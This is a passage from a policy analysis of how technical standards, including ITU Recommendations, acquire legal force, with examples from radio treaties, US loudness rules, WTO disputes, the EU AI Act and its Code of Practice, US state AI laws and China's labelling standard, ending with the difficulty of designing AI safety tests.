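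A disagreement about radar and Wi-Fi shows how slowly a reference to a standard can be updated. Two footnotes in the Radio Regulations deal with frequencies around 5 gigahertz, which Wi-Fi networks share with radars. *WRC 2019 Agenda Item Details*, a guide by the consultancy Transfinite, explains that under the first footnote, stations in the mobile service, which includes Wi-Fi, could not claim protection from radars in the band. In return, the limits on those stations could be no stricter than the radar characteristics and interference criteria in Recommendation M.1638-0 justified. Study groups then replaced that edition with M.1638-1. If the footnote's reference had changed automatically to the new edition, Wi-Fi networks might have had to protect radars that governments had not considered when they agreed to the footnote.

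ITU's 2015 conference ordered studies of the technical and regulatory effects instead of making the change, to ensure that a new reference would not place undue constraints on the services concerned. The next conference took up the matter in 2019. Fang, who followed the item for the Asia-Pacific countries, recorded on 11 November in *Report of the Agenda Item Coordinator during WRC-19* (2019) that the drafting group had reached no agreement. Eight days later, Fang reported that one delegation still had concerns and wanted to postpone approval to the next plenary. The conference eventually removed the Recommendation from both footnotes and referred to one of its own resolutions instead.

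Most updates are less contentious. Before the 2023 conference, a paper from APT, the Asia-Pacific telecoms organisation, listed M.585 as the only cited Recommendation with a newly approved edition. It deals with identity numbers for ships' radios. But even an uncontroversial revision has to wait for the next conference.

### The treaty that says operators "should comply"

The ITU's other set of regulations, the International Telecommunication Regulations, treats Recommendations quite differently. Under the 2012 text, operators "should comply with, to the greatest extent practicable," the relevant Recommendations, and citing a Recommendation does not give it the same legal status as the treaty. The 1988 version has almost the same wording on both points.

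An operator that ignores a Recommendation doesn't breach the treaty, and neither does its government. The 2012 text does require states to encourage service providers to apply the relevant Recommendations "as appropriate", but that wording would make it very hard to prove that a government had failed in its duty.

The two treaties probably differ because a badly set transmitter can disrupt services in a neighbouring country, while a phone company that uses an unusual protocol mainly hurts itself. The 2012 treaty leaves international services to agreements between the operators concerned. By that logic, an AI treaty would need "shall" for its safety standards, which also protect outsiders. But governments accepted "shall" for radio after decades of experience with interference. They have much less experience with serious harm from AI, and "should" is far easier to agree on.

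### Licences, equipment approval and European law

National governments can make a Recommendation compulsory without waiting for a treaty. A convenient way is to write it into the conditions of a licence, because an operator that breaks them can face a penalty or lose the right to operate. India's Unified License, the standard licence for telecoms operators introduced in 2013, requires an operator to tell the government what technology it plans to use and to base that technology on standards from the ITU, India's own Telecommunication Engineering Centre, or another international or industry body.

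The licence condition has more legal force than "should comply" in a treaty, since the government can enforce it. But it allows such a wide choice of standards that an operator could meet it without following a single ITU Recommendation. It mainly keeps out untested or home-made technology. A similar condition that let AI developers choose any recognised safety standard would probably lead many of them to choose the least demanding one.

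Equipment approval is stricter. A regulator names a standard, and manufacturers must show that a product meets it before they can sell the product. American marine radio rules, for example, require equipment for digital selective calling, which lets a ship send a distress alert automatically, to meet a named edition of the ITU's Recommendation M.493. Checking radios before sale is easier than finding faulty ones on ships at sea, and manufacturers have a strong reason to cooperate because they cannot sell the radios otherwise.

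The approach would be harder to apply to AI because models often change after approval, while a radio of a given design stays much the same. Approval before sale would also not cover models that a lab uses only internally.

European law gives Recommendations a smaller role. Article 39 of the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive that member states must write into their own laws, sets an order of preference among standards. The European Commission publishes a list of voluntary standards for networks and services, and governments must encourage their use as far as is strictly necessary for purposes such as interoperability. If the Commission has listed nothing, governments should turn to standards from the European standards bodies. They must encourage ITU Recommendations only if those bodies have no standards either, and must then also encourage standards from ISO, the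 IEC and a European association of postal and telecoms administrations.

The Commission can go further and make a standard on its list compulsory. It may do so only if poor implementation prevents services from working together, and only as far as necessary to fix that and to improve users' freedom of choice. This is a sensible limit in telecoms law, but it means that the power covers interconnection standards and not safety standards. (The EU's AI law relies on harmonised standards instead.)

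### The law on loud advertisements

In the United States, an ITU Recommendation became part of the law on television advertising, although the statute does not mention the ITU. After viewers complained that advertisements were louder than the programmes around them, Congress passed the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act in December 2010. The Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms and broadcasting regulator, to make an industry document compulsory within a year.

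That document was A/85, a recommended practice from the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC), a non-profit body that develops voluntary standards for digital television. A/85 relied on the ITU's Recommendation BS.1770, which sets out how to calculate the loudness of a recording. The statute, as quoted in the FCC's *Implementation of the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act* (2012), required the regulation to cover A/85 "and any successor thereto", but only for advertisements. The FCC's rules took effect in December 2012 and applied to digital broadcasters, cable operators and satellite services.

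By then the ITU had changed its calculation. The old method averaged the sound over the whole advertisement, so quiet passages could offset loud ones. If half of an advertisement was silent, its average sound energy would be half that of the loud part, so the advertiser could make the loud half about 3 decibels louder than a continuous advertisement and still pass. The new method leaves silent and very quiet passages out of the average, a technique known as gating.

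ATSC (2013) announced that a new edition of A/85, dated 12 March 2013, used the ITU's revised method. American agencies can normally incorporate only the edition of a document that they have approved. But Congress had made an exception, and the FCC's *Implementation of the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act* (2013) accepted that the words "any successor" left the agency no discretion over whether to adopt the new edition.

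The FCC could still decide when the new version would become compulsory. Many stations had just bought equipment to comply with the first version, and some would need new software or devices. The agency asked for comments on the timetable and let stations use either method in the meantime. TV Technology's *FCC Makes Minor Alterations to CALM Act* reported that stations had until 4 June 2015 to change over. So even an "automatic" update became compulsory almost 27 months after the industry body published it.

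The law also shows that incorporating a standard can do little if the regulator is unwilling to enforce it. About a decade after the law passed, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote to the FCC that the agency had received thousands of complaints but taken no enforcement action, according to Broadcast Law Blog. The FCC responded quickly by asking for public comment on enforcement. Some of the complaints may not have involved violations, because viewers judge loudness by ear and the rule uses an average. Still, a station could reasonably have concluded that the risk of a fine was small.

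### Trade law and the sardine case

Trade law can push governments towards an international standard that they never chose to adopt. Cihon relied on Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which requires members to base product regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Article 2.5 also protects regulations that follow an international standard and pursue an aim such as safety. Other members must presume that these regulations are not unnecessary obstacles to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise.

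In the leading case, Peru challenged a European Community regulation that allowed only *Sardina pilchardus*, a species that lives mainly in European and Mediterranean waters, to be sold as tinned "sardines". Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's body for food standards, allowed sellers to call this species sardines if they added a qualifying word, such as the name of a country. Peru argued that Europe had ignored the standard.

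In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled for Peru. It held that the European regulation could not have been based on the Codex standard because the two contradicted each other. The judges rejected Europe's argument that the Codex labels would confuse its consumers, finding that the labels were an effective way of telling them which fish they were buying. They also decided that the rule applied to regulations older than the WTO, and that an international standard could count even if it had not been adopted by consensus. A voluntary food standard had in effect overridden a European law, which Europe changed the following year.

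The ruling gives international standards less force than this suggests, because the complaining country has to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate. Peru did so for a standard on labelling tins, but it would be much harder to prove that an ITU standard was good enough to protect the public from a dangerous AI model, especially if the other government had chosen a higher level of protection.

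Article 2.4 applies only when a government regulates. Europe could have complied by having no rule on the name "sardines". If the United States or China had no safety rules for AI products, an international safety standard would not oblige either to write them. Trade law might even discourage a cautious government from exceeding a weak standard. Its exceptions should protect a stricter rule that is well supported, but the government may still have to go through a long dispute to prove that they apply.

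Enforcement has also weakened. The WTO's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Since then, governments that lose a case have been able to stall it by filing an appeal, because the appeal cannot be heard.

### Why a chatbot may fall outside these rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers products but not services. A robot or medical scanner with AI in it is a product, so an importing country's technical requirements for it would normally fall under Article 2.4. But people mostly use the largest AI models over the internet, and the models run on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. No goods cross a border, so this looks much more like a service, although lawyers can disagree about borderline cases such as a model that a customer downloads.

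Trade in services falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which contains much less about standards. Under Article VI, when WTO members judge whether a country's technical requirements for a service are acceptable, they must take account of international standards, but only those that country applies. A government that had never applied an ITU standard on AI would therefore not have to explain departing from it. Under the treaty's annex on telecommunications, members are to promote international standards through bodies that include the ITU and ISO, but they do not have to follow any particular standard.

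Much of GATS also binds a country only in the sectors it has chosen to open. Neven and Mavroidis, in *Mexico*, counted 114 WTO members with specific commitments on telecommunications. Only 69 had accepted all or part of the Reference Paper, a set of principles on telecoms competition. Commitments can differ widely even between neighbours. Of the six South Asian countries listed in López Linaldi's *The Mexico — Telecoms Case* (2009), four had accepted the Reference Paper, Bangladesh had made telecoms commitments without it, and the Maldives had made none.

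### What a panel did with ITU Recommendations

Voluntary texts can influence the meaning of a binding commitment on services. The first WTO dispute to deal only with services was about the cost of phoning Mexico. Under Mexican rules, the company with the most outgoing calls on a route negotiated the price that foreign operators had to pay for completing incoming calls. The same price applied whichever Mexican company handled the calls. On the United States route, the negotiating company was Telmex, the former monopoly. The United States argued that its operators were paying on average two and a half times what the service cost.

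Mexico had accepted the Reference Paper, which requires a dominant operator to connect other companies' calls at "cost-oriented" rates, so the dispute depended on what that phrase meant. The panel looked at how other WTO members calculated costs and, as Neven and Mavroidis recount, also found some guidance in ITU Recommendations on accounting rates, the traditional system for dividing revenue from international calls between phone companies. The panel concluded that the rates should reflect the cost of supplying the service. One acceptable measure was long-run incremental cost, roughly what a company spends over time to carry the extra calls. Telmex's rates were too far above this, and Mexico lost the case in 2004.

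The Recommendations helped the panel interpret an obligation that Mexico had accepted elsewhere, as a dictionary or an expert report might have, but they did not create that obligation. Mexico also cited the ITU's benchmark rates in its own defence, and USTR, the American trade office, replied that the ITU did not present these benchmarks as cost-oriented rates.

Mexico also argued that its charges belonged to the accounting-rate system, and that negotiators had informally agreed in 1997 not to bring disputes about that system. The panel held that this understanding did not release a country from the Reference Paper once the country had accepted it. López Linaldi warns other governments that a country in a WTO dispute will find it hard to defend itself with commitments made outside the WTO. A government that followed an ITU standard on AI might face the same difficulty if the standard conflicted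 with its trade commitments.

Neven and Mavroidis criticise much of the ruling. They are surprised that a panel without special expertise imposed a particular method of measuring cost in such a complex field. They also doubt that the ITU's guidance fitted the case, because it concerned countries where every international call passes through a single gateway, and Mexico had eleven. The second objection seems weaker because, as they explain, Mexico's rules let Telmex set the price for all eleven, so foreign operators had no more choice than if there had been one.

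The criticism does point to a real risk for anyone who writes a voluntary AI standard. A court or trade panel with no technical background may use the standard to decide what "reasonable testing" or "adequate safeguards" means in a law. Its drafters may have written it for a different kind of model, or as modest advice for beginners. They would have no control over this use and perhaps no chance to explain what they meant.

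### Contracts and public purchasing

Private parties can also bind themselves to a standard. If a supplier promises in a contract that its equipment meets a Recommendation, the customer can sue when it doesn't. Governments can do the same on a larger scale as buyers. Under the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which applies only to the members that have joined it, public buyers are to base their technical specifications on international standards where these exist.

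A government department could use a contract to require an AI developer to follow a named testing standard and show the results. This would take weeks or months rather than the years a treaty takes. But only the department could enforce the contract, which might cover only the version of the model that the department bought. A developer with plenty of private business could also turn down the contract.

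### Who decides when the rule changes

Anyone who writes a standard into law has to decide what happens when the standard changes. A fixed reference ties the law to one edition. Companies know exactly what they must do, and elected lawmakers or their regulators have approved the text. But the law can go on requiring a method after engineers have found a better one. This did little harm with loudness, where the worst result was that some advertisements were too loud. With AI, a model could pass an outdated test and be certified as safe despite having abilities that nobody was testing for when the law passed.

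An automatic reference keeps the law up to date, but it also lets whoever revises the standard change the law. Under the American loudness law, that was ATSC, whose members include the kinds of business that have to obey the rule, such as broadcasters and cable companies. The 2013 revision closed a loophole and made the rule slightly stricter, but the statute would have obliged the FCC to adopt a weaker edition too. If an AI safety standard cost developers a great deal of money, the temptation to weaken the next edition would be much greater, particularly if their own employees were drafting it.

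There are compromises between the two. The FCC had no choice about the content of the new edition but controlled the date, which gave stations time to prepare. A law could also give a regulator, say, ninety days to reject an update before it takes effect automatically. Aviation's sixty-day notice period is an international version of this, and is much faster than waiting for a radiocommunication conference. Such a system works only if each government has experts who can read a new edition quickly and recognise a bad one, and many governments don't have them for AI.

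States also choose which standards to adopt, and they can be surprisingly willing. Gadinis (2015), in *Three Pathways to Global Standards*, notes that scores of governments have copied non-binding international standards wholesale into their own law. Gadinis studied standards in finance, including accounting and money laundering, and suggests that each country that adopts a standard makes it more attractive to others. A bank that wants to do business abroad, for example, has good reasons to want its own country to adopt the standard. Critics of the ITU fear that states can be too willing, and that poorer ones take its standards on surveillance technology as ready-made policy.

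For AI safety, the greater difficulty is with the countries that have the most at stake. A small state with no large developers can easily write an ITU safety standard into its law, because hardly any company there will have to change what it does. If the United States and China did the same, their own companies would bear the burden.

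## AI laws that rely on technical standards

Technical standards are central to the European Union's AI Act, which EU lawmakers passed in 2024. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software for choosing job applicants or assisting the police. The Act states most of these rules in broad terms and relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests to add detail to EU laws. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI for *European AI Standards*, which calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

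The Act is therefore a good test of whether governments can turn AI standards into working law. By October 2026, the process had produced one standard with legal effect, and lawmakers had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the other standards were late.

### How the European mechanism works

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 of the Act requires it to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, find that the Act explains this duty much more fully than earlier EU laws did, but still leaves the technical substance to standards. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a guide to the process, describes how those standards come about:

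1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. Its AI request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
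3. National members and other interested parties comment on the draft. The members normally hold a formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish it.
4. The Commission checks whether the published text matches the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. From then on, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A regulator that disagrees has to prove its case.

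The last step is called the presumption of conformity. The standard is still voluntary, so the company could ignore it and use its own evidence to show that people can oversee the software. But it would then have to persuade a regulator without knowing what evidence would be enough.

Some EU product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside inspection, if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards covering all the Act's technical requirements for such systems. The only standard cited so far covers quality management, which is a separate duty, so no manufacturer could use this option if the rules applied today.

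As a fallback for missing standards, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give companies the same presumption. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not comply with the request, or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Under a recital in the Act, which Springlex reproduces, the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity. That restraint makes sense, because a standard that is hard for specialists to write will probably be hard for the Commission too, but it weakens the fallback where the Commission is most likely to need it.

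### One cited standard and a postponed law

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and then a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

The two bodies then decided to shorten their approval process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on a draft went well, they would publish it without a formal vote and deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. They described the measure as exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but it also means that a text can acquire legal effect before its drafters have dealt with known objections.

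The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. The October date was about a year and a half after the original deadline and almost three and a half years after the request.

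CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it claims that it "changes everything". The standard helps a company meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, including procedures for documentation and for controlling a product from design to retirement. Without such procedures, a company that does not record what it changed will struggle to find out why its software began rejecting good applicants. But EN 18286 does not set a level of accuracy for the software or explain how a person should oversee it, so the company needs other standards for both.

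Those other standards were still unfinished in October. The draft on risk management was among the more advanced, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, was collecting comments on it until 11 November. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The published count overstates progress because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

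The delay changed the law itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as the European Trade Union Confederation described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead:

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
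| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

Fixed dates were the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, the date a law took effect would have depended partly on how fast a technical committee worked, and companies with experts on that committee would have had a reason to work slowly. With a fixed date, a company that wants the presumption of conformity has a reason to get the standard finished. But the standards may be late again, and lawmakers would then have to choose between postponing the rules a second time and enforcing them without the standards.

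It is harder to judge how much of the delay the standards caused. The regulation also cites governments' slowness in appointing national authorities. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen insisted that the postponement was "not about backing down from the rules", but TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also notes media reports of lobbying by large technology companies and of complaints from Washington. The standards were certainly late, so the official reason is real, but their lateness also gave a convenient argument to anyone who wanted the delay for other reasons. Any government that makes a law depend on unfinished standards takes the same risk.

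The fallback, common specifications, did not prevent the postponement. The regulation lists their delay, along with delays to standards and guidance, among the reasons the original dates were unworkable.

### Why existing international standards did not fill the gap

ISO and the IEC already had standards on AI management and risk when the Commission needed them. But Europe has been less willing to adopt these than the IEC's electrical standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to work with ISO and the IEC to develop two of the main standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, because of the "specificities of the European context".

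ISO and the AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO's general guidance on risk management, on which its AI guidance builds, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and those are normally the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. An employer might reasonably regard biased hiring software as a small risk to its business if few rejected applicants sue, but under the Act the harm to applicants counts whether or not they sue.

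The Commission gives a similar reason for requesting a new quality management standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. It accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations manage AI, but finds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match what the Act requires.

Companies often mention ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that they take AI safety seriously. Anthropic, for instance, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. To get one, an organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It adopts an AI policy, makes people responsible for it, and sets up procedures for assessing risks and the effects of its systems on people. It also reviews its own performance and corrects problems. An outside auditor checks that all this exists and that staff follow it.

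The auditor does not have to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and the standard does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. Two companies with very different attitudes to risk can both be certified if each follows its own procedures. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about the information security standard ISO 27001, which governs how an organisation works. They argue that AI needs standards for how a deployed model behaves, which is harder because a model may respond differently to prompts that nobody tried before certification.

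Still, a certificate has some value, because it is better for a lab to have somebody responsible for risk, and an auditor may notice if the lab stops following its own rules. But a regulator should not treat the certificate as proof that a product is safe, and European regulators do not have to presume anything from it.

Europe's experience is evidence against the view that a body such as the ITU can write one AI standard for all governments to adopt. The Commission says it prefers to use international standards, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted some ISO and IEC texts on AI, such as the one on terminology. But they decided to write their own on risk, where the law reflects a political choice about whom to protect.

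### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The standards that the Commission requested cover high-risk systems but not the separate duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers of the most advanced of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Supporters of a treaty worry most about these risks, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them.

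A Code of Practice fills the gap. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, took comments from about a thousand participants, and finished in July 2025, about ten months after the opening meeting. They missed their deadline by about ten weeks but were still far quicker than the committee that wrote EN 18286. Their speed is fairly strong support for Roberts and Ziosi's proposal to leave fast-moving questions to faster groups, although they had the advantage of not needing approval from national standards bodies.

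The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, assess each model for systemic risks before release, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer also decides in advance how much risk it will accept. The Commission can question that decision, but the Code does not set one limit for all developers.

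Even these commitments need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines just one of them, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for risk. The developer must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The report applies the methods lawyers use to read statutes, compares the text with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. Engineers might have expected a standard to settle such details.

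By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. (More than 180 organisations have signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the Act's legal duties and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory can point to the Code instead, but does not get the presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards or common specifications can give. The 2026 regulation confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect". It also removes the Commission's power to approve this Code through a formal legal act, which could have made it valid across the EU.

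Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require changes. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

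These powers partly answer the objection that developers will ignore a voluntary text when safety becomes expensive. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that ignores it still faces a regulator with the power to fine it. The EU can therefore perform all four tasks of governing for frontier models. It has set rules, given companies reasons to follow them, and created an office that can check and punish. It did this for the riskiest models without a harmonised standard, which suggests that a capable regulator matters more than the formal status of the technical text. However, the office has not had its powers long enough to show how well it will use them.

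### Two court cases about private standards

The Court of Justice of the European Union has had to decide whether harmonised standards are private documents or law. In the first case, James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin and laid crushed stone bought from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued, and part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for this kind of material. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the European court whether it had the power to interpret such a standard.

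In October 2016 the court decided that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal was part of EU law. Private organisations had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and given it legal effects by citing it. The court also held that the presumption of compliance with European requirements did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the seller's stone was good enough under the contract.

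Under the judgment, if companies and regulators disagree about what EN 18286 requires, judges can make the final decision rather than the drafting committee. A company that follows the standard may also still lose a lawsuit. For example, if a hospital buys faulty diagnostic software, the supplier cannot assume that the presumption of conformity will defeat the hospital's claim.

The second case followed from the first and concerned whether standards bodies can charge people to read a standard that is part of the law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit organisation, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in letting people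 see the standards.

Ho-Dac and Martinez note that this was the first time the court had required disclosure of a harmonised standard in full. The ruling concerned copies that the Commission held, so it did not stop standards bodies from selling their texts. The court's reasoning also depends on the legal effects a standard has once it is cited, and therefore may not help someone who wants to read a draft. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft on AI risk management, which is a small expense for a company but a nuisance for a charity or private citizen who might want to object before the text acquires legal effect.

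Even when a standard is free to read, readers may not know who shaped it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, complained about how the Commission handles AI standards, according to papers published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, then asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop AI standards, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November.

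Ho-Dac and Martinez think there should also be limits on what lawmakers delegate to standards bodies. Elected institutions adopt laws in public, while standards bodies reach consensus through a private process. The European court reserves essential political choices for lawmakers, and many legal scholars include questions about fundamental rights among them. It seems reasonable for engineers to decide how a hiring system should record its decisions, but not how much discrimination is tolerable. They can easily end up deciding that too when they write a standard on accuracy or data quality.

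### California, Texas, Colorado and China

Other governments use standards without waiting for a committee to finish them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

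SB 53 does not tell a developer which standards to use. A company could admit to using very few and still comply, though the admission might embarrass it. Once it has published its framework, however, it is legally required to follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law is somewhat like the aviation rule that lets a country depart from a standard if it reports the difference, except that in aviation every country starts from the same standard.

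SB 53 also requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. It would deter a company from skipping a precaution only if the precaution cost less than $1 million multiplied by the chance of being caught.

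Texas and Colorado wrote laws that let companies use compliance with standards as part of a legal defence. Under a Texas act that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, whose start date state legislators later postponed, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

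NIST's framework is not binding on its own, as Wasi and colleagues note, so these laws give companies a reason to adopt a text they could otherwise ignore. The defence also rewards a company for looking for its own mistakes. But both frameworks mainly concern management, so a company could keep its procedures in good order, release a harmful product and have a better defence than a careless competitor whose product did the same damage. The Texas act also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a federal agency can change what a state law rewards without a vote in Texas.

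China uses the most direct method, a mandatory standard. GB 45438-2025 sets out how companies must label AI-generated content, and it took effect in September 2025 together with government rules that require the labels. Some labels are meant for people to see or hear. The height of a text label on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side, and an audio file can carry a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Other labels are hidden in the file's metadata so that software can identify the company that produced the content.

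Because a forger will leave such a label off, the Chinese rules also require online platforms to check files for hidden labels and to mark content as suspected AI output if they detect signs of it. These checks won't catch everything, but they don't depend on the forger's cooperation. A direct order works well here partly because a label is easy to specify. An inspector can measure the height of a label's text but has no comparable way to measure whether a model is safe.

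| Law | What it does with standards | What a company risks by ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Presumes that companies following a cited standard comply | It must prove compliance in another way |
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers describe their use of standards | Nothing directly, unless it promised to follow them |
| Texas and Colorado acts | Offer a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework | It loses the defence |
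| China's labelling rules | Order companies to follow a national standard | Penalties from regulators |

The Californian design is the easiest to apply to frontier models now, because it works even if no good safety standard exists. The European presumption is more useful to companies, but only after somebody has written a standard good enough to justify it. Either way, a government needs people who can check what companies tell it, and such people are scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found that most had reasonable institutions on paper but were weaker at evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

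The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Texas and Colorado acts do not name an ITU Recommendation on AI, and China's labelling rules rest on a national standard. ISO has an advantage in Europe, where an agreement with CEN allows its standards to be adopted in full as European standards. The American laws are worded loosely enough that companies could still cite an ITU Recommendation. A Californian developer could list one among the international standards it follows, and a Texan company could argue that one is an internationally recognised framework. Neither law requires this, and the companies would need a Recommendation on managing AI risks that was worth citing.

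## Whether standards bodies can write tests for AI safety

An ITU Recommendation on AI would be worth citing in a law only if following it made harm less likely. An engineer could test a modem by connecting it to another and checking whether the data got through. Nobody has such a simple test for whether an AI model is safe, and some critics doubt that a standards committee can write one.

### What a safety test needs

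A usable safety test needs four things:

- a defined property, so that everyone measures the same thing;
- a repeatable procedure, so that two laboratories get about the same result from the same model;
- a pass mark, so that a regulator knows when to act;
- evidence that a model that passes will behave safely when people use it.

Crash tests for cars have all four. The rules specify the speed, the barrier and the dummy, and limit the forces on the dummy's body. Researchers can compare the results with injuries in real accidents.

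Many AI tests have a defined property and a repeatable procedure but no pass mark. ITU's Recommendation F.748.74, *Requirements and framework for evaluation of multimodal foundation models* (2026), covers models that handle images or sound as well as text. One of its measures is word error rate, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, an overview of this work. To calculate it, a tester adds up the words a model gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words spoken. If a recording has 100 words and the model gets 5 wrong, omits 3 and inserts 2, the rate is 10 per cent. Two laboratories with the same recordings should agree on that figure, but a 10 per cent rate may be fine for subtitles and dangerous for a doctor dictating a prescription. A pass mark therefore depends on how people will use the model, and a general-purpose model has a huge number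 of uses.

Evidence about behaviour in use is the hardest to get, partly because the worst failures may be rare. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 test requests. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 requests in a row with no failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million. These figures hold only if the test requests resemble those the model later receives, and an attacker will look for requests unlike the ones tested.

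### What the ITU's Recommendations test

The ITU's main texts on testing advanced AI are two Recommendations on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. F.748.44 sets out a benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models), and F.748.77 gives a general framework for assessment.

F.748.44, the ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), groups its requirements under six headings: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. It covers automatic and manual marking, and its test questions include multiple-choice and open-ended ones at several levels of difficulty. The headings resemble those of a Chinese national standard issued sixteen days earlier, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), which also sorts its measures into understanding and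 generation.

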